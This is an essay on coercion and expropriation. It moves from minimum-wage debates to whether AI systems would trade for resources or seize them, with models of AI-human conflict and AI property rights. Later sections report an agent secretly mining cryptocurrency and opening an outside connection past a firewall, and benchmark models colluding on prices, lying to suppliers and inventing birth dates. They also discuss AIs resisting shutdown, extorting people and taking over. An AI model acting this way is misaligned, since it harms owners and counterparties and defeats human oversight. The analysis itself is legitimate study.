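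The survey is weak evidence about economists in general because it covered only supporters of a higher minimum wage, about 85% of those who received it didn't take part, and the answers were not anonymous. The question was also complicated. It defined liberty as freedom from political or legal restrictions on one's property or freedom of association. To say without qualification that the law was coercive, respondents also had to agree that this was the primary definition of liberty. Someone who thought the law obviously used force but preferred another definition of liberty had no answer that clearly fit their view.

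Vanderslice, one of the signatories, published his answers in *Letters from the Editor*. He ticked "other" and complained that economists understand coercion badly, arguing that someone who hands his wallet to a gunman also prefers the deal to the alternative. He thought that telling the poorest workers to "root hog or die" (fend for themselves) might involve more coercion than a rich democracy should accept.

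Klein used the survey to open a debate in 2007 with Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action*. He defined coercion as physical aggression, or the threat of it, against someone's property, including their body. If a neighbour threatened to punish anyone who paid less than a certain wage, we would all call it coercion, so Klein thought we should say the same of a government that does this. His argument is close to Bastiat's second test for legal plunder. But he did not think coercion was always wrong. He treated liberty as a maxim that gives the right answer "ninety-something percent of the time", and he wanted economists to say openly when they were making an exception.

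Liam Murphy thinks the concept of coercion is too indeterminate to settle such disputes. In his Cato Unbound reply, *Coercion as a Political Concept*, he summarised Nozick's 1969 test: a proposal is coercive if the person would rather never have received it. A poor worker would usually rather have an offer of $5 an hour than no offer, so the offer isn't coercive. But Murphy doubted that a minimum-wage law is coercive either. He described it as a proposal to enforce labour contracts above a certain wage and penalise those below it, which employers should prefer to no enforcement at all.

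That result depends on his choice of baseline. An employer who pays $4 in cash every evening, and never needs a court, would be happier if the government had made no proposal. But Murphy did not rest his case on that result. He also considered a moral baseline, under which the law is coercive only if governments ought to enforce every labour contract, and the two sides disagree about whether they should. He warned that supporters of the minimum wage could do the same by defining a fair exchange as one in which both people have decent options. Contracts below the minimum would then be coercive, and the law would prevent coercion.

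The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended a narrow definition of coercion in Cato Unbound's *Justifying (Some) Coercion*. He held that coercion involves threatening force to achieve some conscious end. Refusing to deal with someone can't be coercion, he argued, because then every negotiation would be coercive and no transaction would be voluntary. He allowed that a monopolist's refusal is more powerful, but thought this made no difference here, because most labour markets are intensely competitive. Vanderslice had ticked a box saying that some employers have enough power to keep wages and employment down. They disagree partly about how many employers a low-paid worker can choose from.

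Epstein also argued that the law limits workers' choices even though it threatens only employers. He cited an old case about a man who used a gun to frighten pupils away from a rival school. The rival schoolmaster could sue, although the man hadn't pointed the gun at him. Klein agreed that workers lose options but preferred to call this "step-coercion", arguing that it isn't coercion itself, just as a stepmother isn't a mother.

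The example of Ann and Ben shows what each side is worried about. Suppose Ben's fallback is 0, so he would get 40 sacks, and the valley passes a law that he must get at least 50. Ann still does better with 50 than with her fallback of 20, so she agrees, and the law moves 10 sacks to Ben. The law could require as much as 80. But if it requires 85, Ann prefers to farm by hand. She gets 20, Ben gets nothing, and a law meant to protect him leaves him 40 sacks worse off. We can work this out without deciding whether the law is coercive.

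In the later exchanges collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Klein accused people like Murphy of treating the state as an overlord that owns everything and lends it to citizens. Murphy replied that if nobody has natural property rights, as the philosopher David Hume thought, the government doesn't have them either. He accepted some rights that exist before any institution, including rights against aggression, but not property rights.

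Murphy also pointed out that Epstein's position was less firm than it sounded. Epstein had said that coercion is justified when it is to the long-term advantage of all, but he supported laws against cartels, even though these do not obviously benefit a cartel's members. Murphy thought that a right of free contract isn't really a right if it can be overridden whenever society gains enough. He shared Epstein's presumption in favour of free contract, and Klein and Epstein both accepted some coercion, so the three were arguing mainly about how strong that presumption should be and what justifies it.

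### From one employer to many

Several philosophers have tried to identify troubling bargains without first agreeing on everyone's property rights. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily, as long as everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. By this standard, Ben's bargain is voluntary if Ann closes her own bridge but involuntary if she burns the public one, although his options are the same in both cases.

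Serena Olsaretti asks whether someone had an acceptable alternative, and she argues that a market might preserve people's freedom while making some of their choices involuntary. She also distinguishes the choice to take part in something from the choices people make within it. A worker who can pick among ten employers may freely choose the bakery over the mill, but that doesn't show that she freely chose to work for an employer at all if she would have starved otherwise.

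This explains why the farmer's lease is troubling, but it doesn't show that anyone has taken anything from him. A woman with appendicitis has no acceptable alternative to surgery, but if a surgeon operates for an ordinary fee, he has produced something valuable and she has paid for it. To call a bargain expropriation, we would have to find something wrong with its terms or with how one party came to have no acceptable alternative.

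Philip Pettit looks instead at the relationship between the two people. For him, one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A mill owner in a remote town may be kind, but if he can ruin any worker on a whim, they all have to stay on good terms with him. Pettit thinks a competitive market protects workers because they can leave. If a second landowner offered Ben 50 sacks in the earlier example, Ben's fallback would rise to 50 and his share of the harvest with Ann to 65, and he would have less need to please her.

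Matt Zwolinski combines these ideas in the graded account of coercion that he offers in place of Hale's. In *Are Markets Coercive?* he judges how much a restriction matters by three factors:

- how important the lost options are to the person's life
- how many alternatives remain
- how directly someone compels the person, with control over her body at one extreme and the impersonal effects of property law at the other.

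He applies them to three arrangements. The last is mandatory arbitration, in which employees must agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

| | Importance of lost options | Alternatives left | Directness of compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company town with one employer and subsistence wages | Very high, since workers may go destitute | None worth having | High, since the employer can fire people at will and govern their daily lives |
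| Competitive labour market with a safety net | Moderate | Many | Low |
| Mandatory arbitration | Significant, though people disagree about how much a jury trial is worth | Depends on how many employers require it | Depends on how easily employees can leave |

The company town is the clearest case for concern, and Zwolinski notes that even Friedrich Hayek, a defender of markets, admitted that a sole employer could coerce. Arbitration is harder to judge. A worker who dislikes it can apply elsewhere if only a few firms require it, but not if nearly all do. A private arbitrator may also be too expensive for her to use, or too close to her employer. We would have to investigate a particular industry before deciding.

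The same factors apply to regulation. Zwolinski thinks a safety rule that keeps workers away from dangerous machines removes a serious kind of coercion and adds a minor one, because employers have many other ways to run a factory. A licensing law that keeps poor people out of a trade may do the reverse.

Zwolinski does not say how to weigh the factors when they conflict. A patient who needs the only existing cure for her disease has lost something vital and has no alternatives, but nobody is giving her orders. A soldier whose sergeant makes him polish his boots twice is under direct command, but over something unimportant. It isn't clear who is under more coercion, or whether the question has an answer. A reader of Zwolinski's summary objected that he defines coercion as using power that institutions back, which would leave out a bandit whom every institution opposes. He could fix this by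 dropping the reference to institutions.

### Does a scale keep the distinction?

Supporters of the scale can say that it preserves the distinction between willing exchange and forced transfer. A robbery at gunpoint is still far from a purchase in a busy market, with the company town somewhere in between, just as a doctor can tell a fever from a normal temperature even though a thermometer has no gap between them. The scale also helps defenders of markets explain why competition is better than monopoly when neither violates anyone's rights, which the moralised definition of coercion can't do.

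The opposite answer is that the scale replaces the distinction with another one. It measures how much pressure someone is under, while expropriation depends on whether somebody took that person's property. A pickpocket who takes $5 from a millionaire commits theft but scores close to zero, because the millionaire has lost nothing important, has many other ways to buy lunch, and hasn't been ordered to do anything. Garnett's two pharmacists put their customers under the same pressure, but only one customer can claim his $50 back.

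The second answer is more convincing about past bargains. If Ben sues Ann for 10 sacks, the judge must decide whether she was entitled to close the bridge, but Ben's position would score about the same on the scale whether she burned the bridge or only told his customer about cheaper oxen. The scale is more useful to the valley's council. The council could build a second bridge to restore Ben's fallback and return the split to 50 sacks each, without deciding who was to blame. By the output test, that bridge might be a waste of timber, since Ann and Ben would still grow 100 sacks and Ben might never cross it.

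## Would AI systems trade for resources or take them?

Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources, since money, energy and computing power are useful both for making paperclips and for curing diseases. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, and many of them fear that it will bring powerful AIs into conflict with the people who own those resources now.

However, people also want one another's property, and they usually get it by paying. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AIs could do the same even if they were misaligned, meaning they had goals their makers did not want. For example, an AI that cared only about paperclips could take a job and spend its wages on them. It might get more by seizing the world's steel, but the plan could fail, and every ally it recruited might expose it. If people then switched it off, it would get no more paperclips.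 An unusually capable AI could also earn unusually high wages, which would give it less reason to take the risk.

Barnett expects people in such an economy to live comfortably on the capital they already own and on government welfare. He worries about the alternative, in which AIs can't own anything and people may modify them at any time, because those AIs would have reason to hide their goals and try to escape. He admits that an AI that wanted to steal for its own sake would not cooperate, but he thinks such goals are rare.

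In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that a shared law matters more in the long run than agreement on the "right" values. He would tolerate a wide range of values in robots that are able and willing to obey the law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with others who look, talk and act differently. Those others need to resemble us only enough to use the same methods.

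*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that we would do far better with an AI that wanted us to get what we want than with one that merely traded with us. Hanson could accept this and still want good laws in case nobody manages to build such an AI. A reader of his article made the sharper objection that if engineers can make robots value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too. Barnett's argument avoids this objection because his AI obeys the law only when doing so benefits it, so we need to know when that is the case.

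### Contracts with a misaligned AI

Salib and Goldstein think that obedience isn't in an AI's interest under present law. A company owns its AI and everything the AI earns. If the AI has goals of its own, pursuing them wastes the company's computing power, so the company has a reason to retrain or delete it. The AI has a reason to prevent that by disabling anyone who might help the company. Threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it, since it already expects the company to shut it down.

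In their model, each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on their ranking, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations between humans and AIs might have a different structure.

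One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. People could still make an AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. Suppose they would get 5,000 by dominating an AI that doesn't resist, and they let it keep 1,500 of that. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if domination is worth only 3,999, people have to give up more than 1,000 to get the AI to obey. That leaves them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, in which case it attacks. The AI would also have reason to doubt a promise of better treatment, since treating it better always leaves people with less.

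Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A court could enforce an agreement to design a vaccine in return for computing time, though it couldn't enforce a contract not to destroy each other, since no court would be left to hear the case after a breach. The AI would need to own property, or anyone could confiscate its earnings. It would also need to be able to sue people who damaged it, or they could force it to accept bad terms by threatening to destroy it. In the model, each exchange earns each side 3, and an attack ends all further trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a successful attack.

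This calculation ignores discounting, which gives later gains less weight than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needed more exchanges, but if the discount is large, no number of exchanges is enough. If each exchange is worth only 95% as much as the one before it, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − 0.95) = 60, far less than 5,000. For trade to be worth more than the attack, each exchange would have to be worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before. That is reasonable if the exchanges are minutes apart, which would fit the billions of contracts Salib and Goldstein imagine, but much less so if they are a year apart.

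Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, an AI that expects humans to attack still does better by attacking too. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AI should trade unless it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 83%. But if trade is worth only 5,100, a 10% chance is enough to make attacking the better choice. Because the AI's choice depends on what it expects humans to do, Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would be some evidence that they meant to cooperate.

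### When taking beats trading

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from the rule that, at first glance, a creature with the power to take people's property would do so if the property was worth more, minus the cost of stealing it, than anything its owners might produce with it. For an AI that might fail, we also need to include its chance of success and the trade it would lose.

Suppose an AI gains 5 a year by trading with people, and it values each year's gain at 95% of the previous year's. Its future trade is worth

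5 + 4.75 + 4.51 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100.

Instead, it could try to seize what people own. It gets 150 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and trade ends either way. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 150*p* on average, so taking beats trading only when *p* is greater than 100/150, or two thirds.

| Situation | Value of future trade | Taking pays if the chance of success is above |
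|---|---|---|
| Trade is worth 5 a year | 100 | 67% |
| Human labour loses value, and trade is worth 2 a year | 40 | 27% |
| Trade is worth 5 a year, but the AI has a 10% chance each year of being shut down | 34 | 23% |

The bottom row shows why an AI's legal security matters. A 10% yearly risk of shutdown reduces the weight the AI gives each following year from 95% to 85.5%. The AI then resembles Olson's ruler who seizes the oxen because he doesn't expect to be around to tax them. A right not to be shut down would raise the threshold from 23% back to 67%, if the AI believed people would honour it.

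The middle row depends on what people can still sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI might hire people even if it were better than them at every task. Their example is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that never has enough computer chips might pay people to look after its servers, because human workers don't use up chips.

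If an AI is short of energy, hiring people is wasteful, because they need energy to stay alive and the AI could do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve. They also accept that contract rights will stop protecting people once the AI has bought whatever resources it wants and no longer values human labour.

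They support their case with evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from conflicts between humans, in which neither side was about to lose its ability to produce anything the other wanted.

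### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that if humans were expropriated, AIs would fear being next. This argument is meant to hold even when human labour is worthless and people live entirely on income from land, shares and other property.

Assadi compares their position to that of Alaskans, who own property worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to deprive Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because frightened owners everywhere would stop working and investing.

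To extend the earlier calculation, suppose an AI gains nothing from trading with people but earns 20 a year from trading with other AIs, which is worth 400 in total. Suppose also that it is certain to succeed if it seizes human property worth 150. If the seizure frightens the other AIs into halving their trade with it, it loses 200 in trade and ends up 50 worse off. If they see humans as a special case and keep trading as before, it gains 150.

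In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Daniel Filan suggested that AIs could treat humans as a special case by drawing an obvious line between those who still produce something useful and those who don't. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will become obsolete when better ones arrive and will then depend on their savings, as people do, so they would be unwise to set a precedent that anyone who has stopped working may be robbed.

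The most capable AIs might have no such fear. Assadi thinks they could still need weaker AIs as workers, who might demand higher wages or go on strike if their savings looked unsafe. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck them first. Both agreed that nobody knows how easy that would be.

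Filan's best counterexample was how humans treat pigs. If fear of setting a bad precedent were a strong motive, people might spare pigs in the hope that future AIs would spare people, but hardly anyone does. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about future AIs in this way, whereas AIs will certainly know that better AIs are coming. He added that pigs don't respect a rule against killing either. This distinction is fair, but we still have no example of a powerful group that protected a useless one mainly to set a precedent.

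His historical evidence has a similar weakness. After the Russian Revolution, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Assadi reports that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so we can't attribute the whole collapse to expropriation. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking from people who ran farms and factories. We should expect output to fall when producers lose what they produce, but we can learn little from this about taking from owners who produce nothing.

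Assadi also expects property rights to affect what companies build. If AIs can keep their wages, a company can recover its training costs only by building AIs that choose to give some of the money back. Filan objected that a company able to do this could probably make its AIs do whatever it wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi agreed that property rights would be much less useful if companies could control AI values forever. But he expects those values to drift over many generations of AIs, and he wants people's property to be secure by then.

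He accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy, since it would have nobody left to frighten. In *The case for AI property rights*, he puts the chance of runaway self-improvement, which might produce such an AI, at 5–10%. He told Filan that even with property rights for AIs, he put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at around 5–10%, and perhaps twice that without them.

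### Why rational parties still fight

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is less hopeful than the article he wrote with Salib. Goldstein uses a model from the political scientist James Fearon, in which war is puzzling because it destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose they are disputing 100 units of resources, a war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 units from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

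They may still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely between humans and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war, and the two sides may analyse the same information in different ways. Either side could try to correct the other by revealing its strengths, but this might also show its opponent how to counter them.

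A change in relative power creates another problem. Suppose people have an even chance of winning a war this year but will have only a 10% chance next year. The AI offers to split the 100 units equally forever. Next year, however, people could expect only 8 from a war, so the AI could demand almost 92. If people foresee this, they may prefer to fight now for an expected 40. Both sides would gain if the AI could bind itself to the equal split, but nobody will be able to enforce its promise. Goldstein expects this to be a serious danger because AI capabilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps.

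He suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully and capping how fast they increase. Salib and Goldstein similarly propose that AIs should keep their rights only if they don't buy weapons or improve themselves without human oversight. Courts would base the penalty for a violation on how much it helped the AI become ungovernable, since it might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade makes an early attack less attractive to people, who would lose the future gains. That's true, but it doesn't stop a stronger AI from demanding better terms later, so preventing that would depend largely on the cap.

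The same difficulties could protect people. AIs that wanted to join forces against humanity would have to agree on their chances of success and trust one another to share the proceeds. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would solve these problems. For example, AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them could secretly give it a flaw.

### Peace on bad terms

Fearon's model implies that some settlement is better for both sides than war, but it may still be terrible for one of them. A critic of Barnett gives the example of an AI that could start a pandemic and offers not to in return for money. People would rather pay than die, so both sides gain compared with a pandemic. But the AI, or a different one, can then ask for much more.

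If people own 50 of the 100 units and their chance of winning a war falls to 5%, they could expect only 4 units from fighting, so they would accept any offer above 4. The AI could then take nearly 46 of their 50 units without hurting anybody. The critic adds that if people became weak enough, even an offer of a painless death in return for not resisting could leave both sides better off than war.

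Under the consent test, this settlement is expropriation, because people give up their property under a threat of force. An observer who saw only a signed agreement and no fighting might mistake it for trade, so the absence of war is poor evidence that AIs are acquiring resources by production.

Barnett replies that harming others usually fails as a strategy because institutions and social norms punish it. If it reliably worked, more people would do it until dishonesty became normal. An AI that extorted money from people would presumably also alarm everyone else who might face the same demand.

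The critic answers that people obey norms partly because nearly all of them strongly want to fit in, and AIs may not. An AI might also act in secret and never make a demand. Suppose it could double its wealth by starting a pandemic, but has a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. Starting the pandemic would leave it with 20% more wealth on average than obeying the law. Barnett's argument works against such an AI only if investigators are good enough that the crime would reduce its expected wealth.

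### What conquerors left behind

Filan also raised the historical argument that technologically advanced societies have often conquered weaker ones and taken what they had. Assadi replied that they rarely took everything. After the conquest of Mexico, members of the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948. The Mongols considered killing the Chinese and turning their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and to tax them.

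These conquerors mostly spared people who were useful to them. Aztec nobles helped the Spanish govern, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. This supports Salib and Goldstein's argument that valuable workers are safer, but it doesn't much help Assadi, who wants to show that AIs would respect the property of people who have no useful work to do.

Assadi accepts that Tasmania came closer to total expropriation. British settlers killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in the early nineteenth century, and the authorities moved most of the survivors to an island settlement, where many died. Some families have descendants today. Assadi thinks AIs would behave differently because they will have shared a property system with people for a long time before they become so much more powerful. The settlers and the Tasmanians had no shared system when they met.

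The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi because they had treaties with the United States. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted them to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Many took up farming, and the Cherokees adopted a government similar to the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and the US government under President Andrew Jackson forced the Cherokees to move to what is now Oklahoma.

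Assadi considers Jackson's policy irrational because it led other tribes to distrust American promises, which made later wars longer and more costly. That may be right, but the United States still acquired most of those tribes' land, so it isn't clear that the policy failed to achieve its aims. He thinks Jefferson's plan, which would have been another peaceful settlement on bad terms, was economically rational, but he doesn't call it just.

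Filan also concluded from the case that property rights may be hard to restore once somebody has broken them. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate people. If there were 100 AIs and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would try would be about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but answered that other AIs might stop the offender to protect the whole system, as the American government should have stopped the settlers.

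Trade is therefore attractive to an AI only while someone can stop or punish an attempt to take resources. Salib and Goldstein point out that this protection can be imperfect. They suggest a shutdown system that works only some of the time, or a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. In the earlier calculation, such measures need to keep the AI's chance of successfully taking resources below 67% when trade with people is worth 5 a year, and below 27% when it is worth 2. So the less people had to offer in trade, the stronger the protection they would need. An AI can also use the money it earns lawfully to improve its chances of taking resources successfully.

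People might eventually have to rely on other AIs to protect them. They would then be in much the same position as the Cherokees, who had signed treaties with the government that was supposed to keep the settlers out.

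## Classifying the ways AI systems acquire resources

AI systems have acquired resources only on a small scale. They have sold things for real money, lied to suppliers in simulated markets and, in at least one case, used their developer's computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Larger cases, such as AI-run firms buying up a country's energy, are still hypothetical. We can apply the consent, title and output tests to all these cases. But the Cherokees' treaties were of little use once nobody would enforce them, which suggests also asking whether people can still refuse the transaction or reverse it later.

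| What the AI does | Consent test | Title test | Output test | Can people refuse or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns fees and rents servers | Production | Not expropriation, but the AI's own share is undecided | Production, if the work is worth more than it costs | Yes, while customers and server owners can stop dealing with it |
| Uses its operator's computers for its own ends | Expropriation | Expropriation | Usually a loss | Yes, if somebody notices in time |
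| Fixes prices with rivals | Not expropriation, if buyers know the price | Depends on whether buyers have a right to competing sellers | A loss on the sales that high prices prevent | Usually |
| Lobbies for favourable property law | Expropriation for Bastiat, if the law takes from others | No verdict in law, because the titles themselves change | Depends on the law | Yes, while voters can repeal it |
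| Outbids people for land and energy | Production | Production | Usually production | Less easily as people's share of income falls |
| Gains concessions by being able to do harm | Expropriation if it makes a threat, unclear if it doesn't | Expropriation, unless people owed it the concession | Often only a transfer | Often not |

### What an AI earns

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models run businesses, has come closest to trying out an agent that earns its own living. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. In 77 hours the models made 12 sales worth about $826 and lost $2,742 overall.

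These businesses pass the consent test, because the customers agreed to the price and the rules required easy refunds, but they do worse on the output test. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but it spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. Astra ranked first because it lost only $89 per business, though it sold nothing. Some of the advertising money was simply transferred to Google, so the real waste was smaller than the losses. Even so, an AI that trades honestly can score worse on output than one that does nothing, as Carla did with her vineyard.

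The title test is harder to apply. The law does not let an AI own anything, so whatever it earns belongs to some person or company. Suppose an agent earns $3,000 a month translating manuals and pays $2,000 for servers. The remaining $1,000 belongs to its operator, so he takes nothing from the agent by spending it on himself, but the agent takes from him if it secretly spends the money on another server. A law that let AIs keep their wages would reverse both results, even if the agent and the operator behaved exactly as before. We therefore can't use legal title to decide what the AI's share ought to be, which is the question that Salib and Goldstein's proposal and Assadi's address.

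Moral title doesn't obviously help with the classification either. On Rothbard's account, a worker owns what she makes because she owns herself. But by the same reasoning, whoever built the AI from chips and electricity they had paid for owns it. A defender of AI rights could answer that parents also make and feed their children but don't own them. Whether an AI is more like a child or a loom depends on whether it has interests of its own, which records of who worked on what can't settle.

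AI agents' lack of legal standing already causes practical problems. Websites require new customers to enter a birth date and accept terms of service, but a program has no birth date and can't bind itself to a contract. An agent therefore has to lie or find a person to fill in the form. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice invented birth dates. Fable 5.2 refused to, calling it "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept terms of service on a business's behalf, and it filed 21 requests for human help.

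Legal ownership also differs from control. A company's shareholders own its AI indirectly, but the few executives and engineers who decide how to train it have much more say in what it does with money.

People can still stop a trading agent quite easily. Its customers can leave, its bank can close the account, and the company that rents it servers can switch them off. Stopping it would be harder if it paid for copies of itself in a dozen countries from accounts its operator didn't know about, even if it had earned all the money honestly.

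### Mining on the company's computers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent that took resources without being asked to. The team was training the agent, ROME, to write software and use tools when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach the internal network and others like cryptocurrency mining.

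The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across training runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their own logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had diverted processors from training to mining cryptocurrency. In one instance it had also opened a connection to an outside computer, through which someone could have reached the server. It had not been instructed to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The team then built training examples in which an agent avoids such behaviour, and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

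The mining fails both the consent test and the title test, since Alibaba owned the processors and had not agreed to this use. But Alibaba also owned the agent, so legally one piece of its property had misused another. A court would probably treat this as a malfunction rather than a theft, unless a person had collected the coins.

Mining a currency like Bitcoin also does badly on the output test, because the network issues new coins at a roughly fixed rate and divides them among miners in proportion to their computing power. Ann and Ben divided their harvest in proportion to their spears. Suppose a network issues 100 coins a day, and an agent adds 1% to the network's computing power. The agent gets about one coin, the other miners together get about one fewer, and the total is still 100. The extra computing makes the network slightly harder to attack, but the company pays for the electricity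 and its training slows down.

The researchers interpret these events as "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. The incident shows that an agent can start acquiring resources without being told to, but not that it wanted money or had any use for it.

On the fourth question, the outside connection was more serious than the mining. The researchers point out that such a connection can bypass a firewall's checks on incoming traffic and weaken human supervision. But it took hardly anything of value, so someone looking only for stolen resources would have worried more about the mining.

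### A price floor of $2.15

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers a small vending business a good preliminary test of whether an AI can manage and acquire economic resources. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running such a business and scores the model on its final bank balance. In the "arena" version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another.

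*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an arena game that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All the models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol to management because this was competition, not fraud. When Opus matched Sol's price, Sol asked management to penalise Opus for breaking the agreement.

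A price agreement, like a title to property, is worth little unless someone enforces it. The simulated management never intervened, so nobody could hold the others to the agreed price of $2.15. Sol could only complain by email, whereas Bastiat's French mill owners had customs officers to keep their Belgian competitor out.

If the agreement had held, the tests would give conflicting results. Suppose the machines would sell 100 bottles a day at a competitive price of $1.80, but only 80 at $2.15. The 80 buyers pay an extra 35 cents each, or $28 in all. The other 20 people go without. If the value they put on a drink is spread evenly between the two prices, it averages $1.975, while each bottle costs $1.50 to supply. The loss from reduced output is therefore 20 × ($1.975 − $1.50) = $9.50.

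The output test counts the $9.50 but not the $28, which buyers are more likely to resent. They paid the $28 willingly, so like Bastiat's tailor, they can call it a taking only if they had a right to buy from competing sellers. Competition law in many countries gives them something like that right.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged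 it for.

These cases are simpler to classify. The second supplier agreed to $1.00 because of a lie, so the bargain fails the consent test. Goods that a supplier sends by mistake arguably still belong to the supplier, so keeping them without telling the supplier fails the title test. Total wealth hardly changes in either case.

The models do not seem to have needed fraud to make money. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, ended the simulated year with an average of $15,515, more than GPT-6 Sol ($14,428), Grok 4.7 ($10,537) or Opus 5.5 ($9,235). We can't conclude that honesty raised its earnings, because the models differ in many other ways. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautions that a model's conduct in a simulation does not prove that it would act the same way in a live business.

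In an older experiment, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Gordon Dai and colleagues let language-model agents rob one another as well as farm and trade. The agents began in violent conflict and came to accept an absolute ruler, after which they mostly cooperated. The experiment is poor evidence of what agents would do now, because the models were much weaker than today's and the researchers had designed the world to explore Hobbes's theory. But an observer who arrived at the end would have seen peaceful farming and trade, and might not have guessed how the peace began.

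### Changing the law and raising the price

Suppose a country reserves enough electricity to supply its households during shortages, and AI-run firms persuade the legislature to sell the reserve to the highest bidder. A firm that took this electricity before the change would have been stealing it, but now it can buy it legally. Nobody forced the legislators, but Bastiat would call the new law plunder if he thought the households were entitled to the reserve.

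We can't use the legal version of the title test to judge the change, because the change is to the titles themselves. The test may also make the change harder to undo. If voters want the reserve back ten years later, the firms can complain that the government is expropriating them, and in law they may be right. Bentham would have some sympathy, because the firms will have built data centres expecting to have that electricity.

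The firms' spending on lobbying is a cost, as it was for Krueger's traders, but the law might still increase output if the firms use the electricity more productively. Laws favouring AI-run firms also don't necessarily harm people. Salib and Goldstein, for example, want AIs to have property rights largely to make people safer.

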